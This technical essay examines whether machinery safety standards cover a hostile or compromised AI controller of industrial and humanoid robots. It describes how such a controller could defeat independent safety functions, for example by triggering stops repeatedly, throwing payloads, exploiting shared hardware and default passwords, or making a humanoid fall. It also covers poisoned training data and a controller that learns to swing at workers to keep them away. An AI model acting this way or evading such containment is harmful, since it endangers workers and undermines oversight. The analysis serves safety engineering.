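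A factor of twenty still matters if the designer had judged 10⁻⁴ a year to be the highest risk that workers should bear. More frequent testing would not bring the risk back down to that level. Monthly tests reduce the danger from rare demands, because a fault then lasts two weeks on average instead of six months, but under constant demand a fault causes harm long before a technician can find it. The designer would need a function that fails only once in 10,000 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which falls in the SIL 3 band. In this example, planning for a hostile controller raises the requirement by one SIL grade, which is expensive but feasible.

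The automatic stop in the robot cell would lose much less, because workers already trigger it several times a shift by walking in. A hostile controller can't directly make them walk in more often, but it could drop a part every ten minutes, and someone would have to go in and pick it up.

This arithmetic does not cover design faults, which a hostile controller can look for by trying unusual combinations of speed, position and timing. The designer has to rely on careful development and testing to guard against those faults.

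### Wear from repeated stops

The calculation also assumes that the function does not fail sooner if it acts more often. That is reasonable for electronics but not for a contactor, the heavy switch that cuts power to the arm's motors, because its contacts wear a little each time they open.

Manufacturers describe this wear with a figure called B10d, the number of operations after which 10 percent of the switches have failed dangerously. ISO 13849-1 converts it into a mean time to dangerous failure:

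mean time = B10d ÷ (0.1 × operations per year).

In a cell that runs all year and stops once an hour (8,760 operations a year), a contactor with a B10d of 2 million operations has a mean time to dangerous failure of about 2,280 years. If the cell stops once a minute (525,600 operations a year), the mean time falls to 38 years.

The 38-year average is misleading for a part that wears out, even though it sounds longer than anyone would keep the robot. One in ten contactors will have failed dangerously by 2 million operations, which takes 3.8 years at one stop a minute and 228 years at one stop an hour.

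The robot cell has two contactors, so one failure does not leave the worker unprotected. If 5 percent of failures affect both, as in the earlier example of common causes, the pair would fail together about once in 760 years under the faster wear and once in 46,000 years under the slower. The attack substantially reduces the safety margin, but it would take a long time to hurt anyone.

Repeated stops are also conspicuous, since an arm that stops every minute produces almost nothing and a supervisor would probably investigate within the hour. The safety controller can make an investigation more certain by counting its own stops. After ten in an hour, for instance, it could keep the power off until a technician has examined the machine. The safety controller has to keep this count itself, because a hostile motion controller could report that everything was fine.

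### What the argument assumes

Persistence alone gets a hostile controller surprisingly little. But the calculations let it do only one thing, which is to trigger the safety function and hope that it is broken. They are valid if four conditions hold:

1. The safety functions cover every motion that could hurt someone.
2. They share nothing with the ordinary controller that it could alter.
3. Nobody can reconfigure them from the ordinary controller.
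4. Stopping the machine is safe.

The robot cell comes close to meeting all four. Its arm is bolted to the floor and fenced in, and its brakes hold the arm once the power is off. Its safety controller has its own scanner and switches and receives no messages from the AI controller. The known exception is the gripper, which could throw a part over the fence without triggering any safety function.

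### Payloads and places

The thrown part is one example of a wider problem with the first condition. A safety controller that measures speed and position cannot detect what the arm is holding. Suppose the controller limits the arm's force to 100 newtons. If a rounded gripper presses on a worker's hand with that force over one square centimetre, the pressure is 1 newton per square millimetre. If the arm is holding a piece of sheet metal whose edge touches the hand over one square millimetre, the same force produces a hundred times the pressure, and the metal will probably cut.

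An arm carrying a syringe, a pan of hot oil or a bottle of acid could do harm at any speed. It could also drop the bottle onto someone below without moving towards them.

IEC's requirement to determine the controller's foreseeable failure modes can help here if the designer reads it broadly. The designer would assume that the AI controller may send any command the motors can carry out, rather than only make likely mistakes, and would identify which commands could injure someone. For a fixed arm, the set of dangerous commands is large but limited, because the arm has a known reach, top speed and maximum load. Protecting against them usually requires a stronger fence, a longer safety distance and a lock on the gripper, which take up some floor space and somewhat reduce output.

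That list of harmful commands is complete only for the objects the designer knew about. If the factory switches from plastic lids to glass bottles, the same safety functions cover less of the danger. The factory would have to repeat the assessment whenever the payload changes in a way that affects safety.

For a mobile robot, the designer also has to consider every place it can reach. A laser scanner that stops the robot when something is in its way will prevent most collisions, but it will not prevent the robot from parking across a fire exit or pushing a trolley whose load sticks out above the height the scanner covers. In a hospital, a robot could bring a patient the wrong medicine without coming near anyone at a dangerous speed. That last case may not be a matter for machine safety, but a hostile controller could kill someone this way while every safety function worked.

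### Shared hardware

The second condition conflicts with how manufacturers now build industrial controls. In slides on combined control and safety systems for process plants, the 61508 Association (2023) describes physically separate, independent designs as typical of older equipment. Integrated systems are increasingly common, though designs that run control and safety in the same logic unit are still few. All of these arrangements carry independent certification to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508.

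Manufacturers have good reasons to integrate control and protection. Engineers can use one set of tools for both, and some combined designs detect more of their own faults. Depending on the product, the two functions may still have separate processors, sensor connections and safety communications. But shared tools may allow one laptop to program both functions, so an intruder who gained control of it could reprogram both.

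If a safety controller is built into a machine's ordinary controls, ISO requires the designer to show that, under both normal and faulty conditions, the other functions can't affect the safety functions, for example by blocking or delaying them. The designer can separate the two with separate processors or a certified safety core.

Whether a demonstration of independence covers a hostile controller depends on the designer's method. If the hardware physically prevents the ordinary software from writing to the safety processor's memory, that protection works whether the attempt is accidental or malicious. If the designer only injected a few hundred typical faults and saw that the stop still worked, the result is weak evidence that the stop would work against a controller looking for the one sequence of messages that delays it.

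Clause 7.6.2.7 of the 1997 draft sets stricter tests for protective systems that a designer wants to count as independent of each other. They must work in different ways and use different kinds of equipment. They may not share parts or services, such as a power supply, whose failure could make them all fail dangerously. They may not share operating, maintenance or test procedures, and they must be physically separated so that foreseeable failures do not spread.

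The IEC wrote these tests with accidents in mind, but a designer could usefully apply them to the boundary between the AI controller and the safety controller. The ban on common maintenance procedures nearly deals with the dismissed contractor, who would then need two sets of access. However, the next clause lets designers fail the tests if they can show that a common failure is improbable enough. That exception is reasonable for power cuts, but for an intruder it again requires a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

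A safety check can also share a path with the commands it is supposed to check. The survey *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) describes attacks that exploit the interval between a command's safety check and its execution. The check can be correct and still fail to protect anyone, because the robot carries out something other than what was checked. The scanner and speed sensor in the robot cell avoid this problem by measuring where people are and how fast the arm is moving, regardless of what command the motion controller approved.

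### A mobile robot with a separate safety controller

Most security experiments on robots have focused on taking over the ordinary controller. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta and colleagues took over the controller of an ABB industrial arm. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) describes a later exercise in which specialists attacked an industrial installation of several robots that used ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. The attackers reached most of their goals, even where the owners had applied recommended hardening, but dedicated security software protected some of the robots from direct attack.

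These results give designers good reason to expect hostile commands, which supports the assumption behind the independence argument. They are not evidence that separate safety functions would fail to stop the robots.

An attack described in *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) is more damaging to the argument. The target was a mobile robot for industrial transport that can carry up to 250 kilograms. It had the kind of protection the standards encourage, with safety-rated laser scanners connected to a dedicated safety controller that cut motor power when an object came too close. A block diagram would have shown control and protection as separate.

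But the safety controller was connected to the robot's internal network, and the robot ran its own wireless hotspot with a default password. Someone who joined that network could retrieve the safety program, change it and load it back. The changes could disable both the scanners and the emergency stop, so separating the safety functions did not protect them in this case. The manufacturer has acknowledged and fixed the flaw. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) lists what looks like the same or a closely related problem, in which default credentials on a safety controller from the German company SICK allowed someone to disable safety features.

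A defender of the independence argument can fairly reply that leaving a default password on a safety controller was ordinary negligence, and that the repair did not require a new theory of safety. The third condition is probably the easiest of the four to restore. A manufacturer can remove the connection, or add a key switch that must be turned before the safety controller accepts changes. Still, the intruders in the Triton case also reached a certified safety controller over a network, so the mistake is not confined to small mobile robots.

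The problem recurs because people need to change safety settings. Factories move shelves, replace grippers and adjust speeds, and IEC 62061 has a clause on setting safety parameters through software. ISO allows only authorised people to modify safety software. This rule works against a curious operator, but the safety controller cannot distinguish an intruder who has the right password from an authorised person.

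Mobile robots also have a subtler version of the problem, in which the stored safety settings are all correct and unchanged. A robot needs a long protective field in front of it at full speed and a short one when it moves slowly through a narrow door, so its safety controller switches between fields that the manufacturer set in advance. If the navigation computer chooses the field, a hostile navigation computer can select the short one and then drive at full speed. The designer can prevent this by having the safety controller choose the field from its own measurement of speed.

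### Safety filters on a humanoid robot

Robots that share a room with people can't get much done if they stop whenever somebody comes near. Some developers therefore use a safety filter, which is software between the robot's controller and its motors. The filter passes on safe commands unchanged. If a command would bring the robot too close to an obstacle, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the safety rules. This extends the independence argument to a more flexible machine, because the filter can work with any controller, including a large learned model.

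In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven such filters in simulation and on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. The attacker was an ordinary user who, without breaking into anything, asked the robot to do one more legitimate task before finishing its current one. The robot could complete each task safely when it did them separately, but when it did the added task first and then returned to the original one, it hit an obstacle or got stuck.

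All seven filters failed in at least one such scenario. The team tested one scenario per filter on the real robot, using only its upper body and one fixed obstacle, and reproduced the simulated failure every time. In simulated scenarios that the team already knew to be vulnerable, an automated search found a working attack in about 65 percent of its trials, compared with 35 percent for random guessing. An attacker would therefore have little need for the automated search.

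In one case the team examined closely, the filter detected the obstacle and commanded the arm to move away, but too slowly for the speed the arm had already reached. A more aggressive setting prevented that collision, but when the setting was raised beyond a certain value, the attack worked again because the filter commanded a movement the arm couldn't perform. These filters evaluate only the present moment, so a series of individually acceptable commands can lead to a position with no safe way out.

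The experiment's limits matter for the independence argument. Bao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew exactly which filter the robot used and how its makers had set it, and they cannot say how common vulnerable situations are in ordinary use. The filters came from a research testbed and were not safety functions built to ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061. A separate controller that cut the power at a generous distance might well have stopped the arm in time, as it would in the robot cell.

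On the other hand, the attacker was much weaker than a hostile controller. A user who adds a task influences the robot's movements only indirectly, while a hostile controller chooses every command the filter receives. It could therefore cause any of these failures and probably others. A developer who wants to use a filter in place of separate protection would need evidence that it withstands the worst sequence of commands, not just that it performs well on average in normal tasks. Bao and colleagues think that fully removing this weakness would require filters that look ahead and guarantee that a safe command will always exist, which is still an open research problem.

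### Machines that cannot safely stop

Cutting the power works for the robot cell because the arm then stays where it is. It works less well for a transport robot, which may stop in a doorway while carrying 250 kilograms. For a humanoid that balances on two legs, it may be the most dangerous thing a safety function could do, because the robot can fall over without power.

Bao and colleagues warn that existing emergency stops, or a switch to a fixed recovery posture, can make a humanoid fall or hit something. Years earlier, *Security Landscape for Robotics* raised the related concern that a mechanism able to halt an entire compromised system would be prone to problems.

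If the moving parts of the arm in the robot cell weigh 20 kilograms and travel at the permitted 250 millimetres per second, they carry about 0.6 joules. A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 530 joules when it falls flat. Only part of that would go into a person underneath, but even a small part is far more than the arm could deliver at that speed.

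This also invalidates the calculation about constant demands, in which the breakdown rate limited the danger because harm occurred only if the safety function failed. If the stop itself can injure someone, any demand could cause an injury even when every component works, so a better SIL makes no difference and a hostile controller would not have to keep trying for 500 years. It could lean the robot over a patient's bed and then exceed the speed limit to trigger the stop. The safety controller would cut the power and drop the robot on the patient.

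A wheeled base or a permanently stable posture would avoid the problem, but the robot couldn't climb stairs or do some of the other things people want legs for. The robot could also crouch before the power goes off, but something has to keep it balanced for those few seconds, and the designer can't give that job to the controller that may be hostile. The safety system would need its own balance controller, with its own sensors and enough authority over the motors to override the original controller.

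Lundteigen notes that control functions fall within functional safety when safety depends on their continuous operation. Balance would be such a function whenever people are close enough for the robot to fall on them. Even SIL 1, the lowest grade, allows no more than one dangerous failure in about 11 years of operation. The balance controller would have to stay within that limit even if a hostile controller put the robot into the most awkward positions it could find before each takeover.

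If a manufacturer can build such a balance controller, the independence argument works for humanoids too, because safety then doesn't depend on the AI controller's reliability. Otherwise, people have to stay further from the robot than it can fall. A factory can keep them that far away with a fence and an interlocked door, but a robot helping at a hospital bedside has to work within that distance.

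## Which standards cover a compromised AI controller

If separate safety functions can stop every dangerous motion, they protect a worker from the AI controller no matter which standard applies to the controller. People near a bedside humanoid, or near an arm that can throw what it holds, don't have that protection. Their safety depends partly on the AI controller, so it also depends on whether any standard limits what the controller may command.

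### The argument for a gap

The argument that no standard does so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety standards cover faults and predictable human behaviour.
2. Security standards cover unauthorised acts.
3. An AI controller that issues harmful commands with valid authority is neither faulty nor predictably misused, and it does nothing unauthorised.
4. Such a controller therefore falls outside both groups of standards.

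The first premise is roughly right for ISO 12100:2010 but wrong for IEC 61508, which has included malevolent action in its hazard analysis since 2010. The second premise fits most of IEC 62443, with a few exceptions such as input validation.

The third premise is flawed because an authorised command can result from an unauthorised act. An intruder who rewrites the AI controller's software gains its permission to move the arm, so every command is authorised even though the rewriting was not. A security standard can apply to the rewriting even if it has no requirement about the commands.

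A standard can cover a danger in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, it requires someone to consider the danger, which a manufacturer can often do with a paragraph in the risk assessment. In the strong sense, it contains a requirement that an assessor could check, for instance by testing a stop function or inspecting a log.

### Five causes of the same swing

Suppose the arm in the robot cell swings towards the open side just as a worker steps in with a new bin. The AI controller performs no safety function, and the motion controller accepts the path because it comes from an authorised sender. There are at least five ways this could happen:

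1. An intruder gets in through the factory network and alters the AI controller's software.
2. Someone who handles the metal parts earlier puts patterned stickers on them. The camera records the stickers accurately, but they lead the AI controller to mistake the open side for the conveyor.
3. Someone at the company that prepared the training images planted examples that teach the model to swing outwards whenever it sees a yellow glove.
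4. A shift supervisor with a valid login orders the AI controller to set the next part down where a colleague is standing, hoping to injure the colleague.
5. Nobody interfered. Training rewarded the number of parts moved, and the arm slows down when people come near. The AI controller learned that swinging at people keeps them away.

The AI controller is compromised in the first three cases. In the fourth, it is compromised only if its "operator" is the factory rather than the supervisor. In the fifth, it is hostile but not compromised.

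The scanner and the automatic stop should protect the worker every time. On a machine without them, people would depend on the requirements in this table, where "draft" means the October 2025 draft of ISO 12100:

| Cause | ISO 12100 | IEC 61508:2010 | IEC 62443 | IEC TS 63074:2023 | European Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered software | 2010: excluded as an attack. Draft: designer must consider it | Identify the hazard if foreseeable | Detect and report the change | Only as a route to the safety controller | Withstand foreseeable attacks; protect and log the software if it is critical |
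| Misleading input | 2010: excluded as an attack. Draft: unclear | Identify the hazard if foreseeable | Check the form and range of the input | Only if it affects the safety controller | Withstand foreseeable attacks |
| Model tampered with before delivery | 2010: excluded as a crime. Draft: covered if it is a "cyber threat" | Identify the hazard if foreseeable | Secure development by the component maker | Only if it affects the safety controller | Protection against corruption, though mostly of the finished machine |
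| Harmful order from an authorised user | 2010: excluded as a crime. Draft: probably excluded | Identify the hazard if foreseeable | Record the order; at SL 4, the system can require a second person's approval | Only if it affects the safety controller | General duty to prevent hazardous situations |
| Learned behaviour, no attacker | Covered as a malfunction | Covered as a dangerous failure of the ordinary controls | No specific requirement | Excluded | General duty; limits on task and movement if the system is "self-evolving" |

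Altered software is the best covered of the five. IEC 62443 requires the system to report such changes, and an assessor can test this by changing a file on the AI controller. The Machinery Regulation also requires protection for software that is critical to the machine's compliance, but a manufacturer who relies entirely on separate safety functions can argue that the AI controller's software is not critical. This argument holds while the separation works. If the safety functions miss a motion, such as a thrown part, the machine lacks both a safeguard against it and protection for the software that could cause it. The regulation's duty to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties would still apply.

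Stickers are harder to deal with. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the unaltered Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI in and around safety functions. It divides malicious inputs into two kinds. Some disrupt the software's execution, for example by overflowing its memory, and ordinary security standards such as IEC 62443 cover those. Others leave the software running normally but cause the model to compute the wrong output. For the second kind, ISO and IEC consider existing standards for non-AI systems "not sufficient". An image of a sticker has the right size, format and range of colours, so input validation would normally accept it.

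The same misperception can happen by accident. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned software, gives the example of a laser-based distance sensor that an attacker's light pulse or an unlucky reflection can mislead in the same way. Under ISO 12100:2010, a designer is allowed to ignore the sticker but must still consider glare from a shiny metal part. Testing for glare helps less against attackers, because they use optimisation to find a pattern that works, and a pattern that fools one model often fools others.

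TR 5469 recommends analysing who might attack and who might be harmed. If they are the same people, it sometimes allows the designer to leave out protection. That could be reasonable for a hobbyist's machine, but in the robot cell the person who gets hurt is not the one who prepared the sticker.

If someone planted the training examples, the tampered model still passes the integrity checks, because it is the version the manufacturer approved. TR 5469 calls this model poisoning and describes protecting data collection and training as a known issue, but it has no binding requirements. Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 requires a component maker to secure its development process and manage risks from components that others supply. Its 2018 edition is about conventional products, so an assessor would have to decide whether a purchased set of images counts as a component. The assessor could then check who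 was able to edit the images, but not whether the finished model is free of hidden behaviour.

IEC 61508 is the only one of these documents that clearly covers the supervisor's order. Its clause refers to malevolent *or* unauthorised action, and the order was malevolent even though the supervisor was authorised to give orders. A filter for threatening language would probably not help. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction without any harmful words can still cause a hazardous action, because checks on text do not verify what the machine will physically do. For example, the order "Put the next part on the trolley by the door" could injure someone standing there.

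The learned swing is the clearest case for the Machinery Regulation's newer wording on AI. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots, describes the regulation's references to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" as an attempt to prepare it for future technology. Point 1.2.1 requires that the control systems of such machines not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. This rule applies even without an attacker, but it may not cover an AI controller that stopped learning before it was sold. A swing inside the permitted space would break the rule only if the manufacturer had defined the task narrowly enough to exclude it.

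It is therefore false that a harmful AI controller falls outside both groups of standards. IEC 61508 includes the hazard in all five cases, provided it is reasonably foreseeable. But it mostly covers the hazard in the weak sense, and few machine builders use it directly. It is still true, more narrowly, that if an AI controller's software is unaltered and its authority is valid, almost nothing in these documents requires its commands to be harmless, and they rely on something else to make a harmful command safe.

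### AI that commands motion and AI that protects people

The gap would be smaller if the AI controller counted as a safety function, but it only commands motion, so it needs neither a SIL nor a performance level. If the factory replaced the cell's laser scanner with a camera and a neural network that detects people, that network would perform part of a safety function and would need one of these ratings, because the arm would not stop if the network missed a worker.

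*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift whose AI protects people by detecting an imminent collision and applying the emergency brake. If another AI system steered the forklift towards people, it could cause an equally harmful collision, but functional safety standards would require much less of it.

TR 5469 classifies the role of AI with six usage levels:

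| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | A neural network detects workers and orders the stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | AI looks for signs of wear in the power switches |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes part of the safety controller's program |
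| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | An AI tool helps develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | AI whose motions trigger the automatic stop more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and behaviour control | AI on an isolated computer that counts finished parts |

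A second scale describes how well existing methods work for the technology:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods fill the gap.

One product can contain components of several classes. The ordinary software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III. The boundary between II and III depends on what engineers can demonstrate, so better methods could move an unchanged network from class III to class II.

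Under TR 5469, class II technology needs extra requirements at usage levels A1 to C, and no adequate set is known for class III at those levels. At level D, existing risk reduction concepts are enough for all three classes. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning while in use. The developer of a class III AI controller therefore has a strong reason to claim level D.

Whether the robot cell's AI controller qualifies is debatable. Its separation from the safety controller suggests level D. But TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and a hostile controller can raise that rate from one stop a day to one a minute. A strict assessor could therefore choose level C, which would leave a class III controller with no accepted route. Most industrial robots with learned planners might be in the same position, which ISO and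 IEC probably didn't intend. The classification doesn't settle the matter, because it is only an example in a report without requirements.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how a developer can apply the scale. The AI helps operators understand how a hydrogen leak is spreading, and a separate emergency shutdown uses conventional safety logic. The paper places the AI at level D, which is defensible. However, an operator who trusts a falsely reassuring prediction might act later, and the shutdown would then have to activate more often. This would point to level C, based on the example in TR 5469.

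### Class II, class III and the third edition of IEC 61508

The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 uses the classes, previously only an example, to define its scope. The standard applies to class I software algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope does not mention class III algorithms. According to a note, the concept of SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class.

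A manufacturer could therefore sell a SIL 3-rated computer that runs a class III neural network. The rating would apply to the processor and its fault detection but not to the network's decisions. Buyers could easily miss this limit on a data sheet.

According to IEC's summary of the final draft, the scope clarifies how AI is treated based on its software technology class, though the published wording could still differ.

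A class III AI controller can still command motion even though class III is left out, because the scope concerns software in safety-related systems and a separate AI controller is part of the machine's ordinary controls. IEC 61508 thus allows the software that is hardest to assess only in a role where the standard sets few requirements for it. This is sensible if the protection meets all four containment conditions, but not otherwise.

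TS 22440 is not finished. The ISO/IEC entry for Part 3 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains examples, lists that part as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still described the specification as under development. If IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 as expected, it may refer class II developers to a specification that has not yet been published.

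Part 1 of TS 22440 will contain the requirements. According to DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, it covers AI within a safety function, AI as a tool for developing safety functions, and non-AI safety functions that keep a system using AI safe. The robot cell falls into the third category. BSI, Britain's standards body, describes the series as including general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Considerations are weaker than requirements, so TS 22440 may not add much protection against a compromised AI controller.

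Feng and colleagues are more optimistic about TR 5469, which they believe formalises the convergence of safety and security. TR 5469 discusses both, but a note in its clause on malicious inputs excludes how to control malevolent action arising from a cybersecurity threat. It covers only how to achieve functional safety despite such a threat, which is some convergence but much less than a joint method.

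European law also focuses on AI that protects people. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. This requirement does not cover AI that only commands motion.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment to the EU Machinery Regulation, also changed how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery. Ståhl and Romani say workers are in limbo until the European Commission adds equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, because voluntary standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee. The Commission could use the delay to write rules for AI that commands motion,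 but it is not obliged to.

### Starting from the harmful motion

An engineer could object that the five causes don't matter, because hazard analysis can start from the motion and a separate stop works no matter what caused the motion.

This objection is strong because the four malicious cases all have innocent counterparts. A faulty update can do what the intruder did, glare can act like a sticker, careless labelling can act like planted images, and a hurried supervisor can give the same order without meaning any harm. ISO 12100:2010 covers these as malfunctions or foreseeable misuse, so a thorough designer has already listed the resulting motion without thinking about attackers.

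System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, is well suited to this. The analyst lists each command a controller can give and asks when it would be hazardous to give it, withhold it, or give it too early or too late. For example, the command "Move to the conveyor" is hazardous if a person is in the path. The analyst then derives a constraint, such as a maximum speed of 250 millimetres per second while anyone is near, and assigns it to the safety controller.

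An assessor could check the resulting requirement in the strong sense by disconnecting the AI controller, connecting a laptop in its place, and commanding the fastest and most awkward paths the motors can carry out. If a test object at the open side always triggers the limit in time, the measure works for every cause on the list. None of the clauses in the table explicitly requires this test, but a designer could run it for a few critical motions in an afternoon.

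The weak point is the estimate of probability, as with the thrown part that a designer dismissed as too unlikely. The designer might have reasoned as follows:

- The AI controller makes a dangerous error at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest rate that IEC 61508 allows a designer to claim for ordinary controls.
- One such error in a thousand opens the gripper at the wrong moment while the arm points at the aisle.
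- Someone is in the aisle a tenth of the time.

The product is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about once in 114,000 years. Most designers would accept that risk without another safeguard. The first two factors no longer apply if the controller is hostile. If it throws a part every minute and each part hits whoever is in the aisle, it will need about ten attempts on average to hit someone.

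The objection therefore holds only if the designer also ignores what would cause a motion when deciding whether it needs a safeguard. A standard could require designers to show, for every motion that could kill someone, a measure that works even if the ordinary controller commands the motion deliberately. This requirement would be easy to write and check. IEC 61508 comes close to it, but leaves designers to judge how likely a malevolent action is.

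A robot in a home or hospital could hardly meet such a requirement, because no designer could list every harmful action in advance.

### Learned misbehaviour as a systematic failure

Another reply is that the learned swing is a fault, so safety standards already cover it. IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one that has a deterministic link to a cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate. The learned swing fits this definition well because the model will plan the same swing whenever it is given the same images, every copy has the problem, and only retraining or redesign will remove it.

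The definition doesn't mention motive, so it also covers a model trained on planted examples and a model that stickers can mislead. On this reading, the third premise of the argument is wrong in at least three of the five cases, because a faulty controller can still have valid authority.

Whether the swing counts as a failure depends on what the manufacturer required. In the July 2026 draft of ISO 12100, which Certifico reproduces in part, a failure is the loss of an item's ability to perform as required. A fault is the inability to perform as required because of an internal state, and it can come from a deficient specification. If the only written requirement for the AI controller is to move forty parts a minute, it is performing as required even if it frightens workers away to do so. The deficiency is in the specification, so an assessor who checks the controller against it will find nothing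 wrong.

TR 5469 describes a similar problem, reward hacking, in which an AI finds a solution that scores well but violates the assumptions behind the task. Its example is a system rewarded for detecting people, which therefore follows them with its sensors and misses events elsewhere. The report suggests using an independent system to verify the rewards that the first one reports. This would help only if the second system measured something the designers cared about, such as how close the arm came to people.

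Calling the swing a systematic failure also adds few requirements for the AI controller. IEC 61508's development rules against systematic failures apply to safety-related software, not to an AI controller that only commands motion. The designer has to consider the controller's dangerous failures when specifying the protection around it, so the requirements again fall on the stop.

If the AI did perform a safety function, the rules would apply but would be difficult to follow. TR 5469 gives several reasons:

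- The training data take the place of a detailed specification, so an assessor can't trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement.
- Engineers can't test one safety measure separately from the others. Adding images of workers in yellow gloves may improve the detection of gloves and worsen the detection of something else.
- Tests that follow the structure of a conventional program don't work well, because the structure of a neural network does not match the structure of the problem.
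- The surroundings can drift away from the training data after installation, for example when the factory changes its lighting.

Statistical testing is an alternative, but it takes a long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a controller makes fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors an hour, a manufacturer needs about 3 ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous error. That is 34 years for one cell, or about four months for a hundred cells. The result would be decent evidence that random mistakes are rare in similar conditions, but it would be almost no evidence about the effect of the planted examples if nobody wore yellow gloves during the trial.

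### What an assessor could check

An assessor can check the layer around the AI controller much more easily than the model inside it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and language into robot movements, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that industry cannot deploy these models as unconstrained controllers and must combine them with certified safety mechanisms, because ISO 10218 and a related specification require force limits, speed monitoring and safety-rated stops.

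The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 strengthens that layer. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the new edition sets out functional safety requirements in more detail and aligns them with the current editions of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. These requirements give an assessor plenty to test, but they cover the robot's safety functions, not its planner's goals or patterns of behavior.

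TR 5469 offers a more flexible version of the same idea, a supervision function that keeps the AI within a safe range of actions. This function can be non-AI software, so engineers can develop it under existing standards. Fixed limits may have to be so tight that the AI merely imitates the limiter, which leaves little reason to use AI. For machines with momentum, TR 5469 describes limits that depend on the machine's state and on the worst command the controller could give. An assessor could check the mathematics behind such a limit, provided the model of the machine is accurate.

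Commercial pressure discourages a strict outer layer. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) notes that overly cautious stops reduce efficiency, so some researchers have built safety awareness into the robot's reasoning and sensing. If a manufacturer relaxes the outer layer because the model seems to behave safely, the model has taken over part of a safety function. It should then move from usage level C or D to A1, where no accepted route exists for class III. An assessor could check for this by asking whether the safety case would still hold if the model did the opposite of what its developers expect.

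Updates add a further difficulty. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) explains that robot safety standards assume a robot's behaviour stays fixed after certification, and that there is no clear way to recertify a robot as it learns. There is also no agreed way to audit a learned change. The paper finds that changes are easier to audit if they are outside the main model, for instance in a small add-on.

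The laptop test largely avoids this difficulty because it does not involve the AI controller. A factory that updates the AI controller every month would have to repeat the test only when something else changes, such as the gripper, the payload or the safety settings, but it would have to renew any evidence about the AI controller's behaviour with every update.
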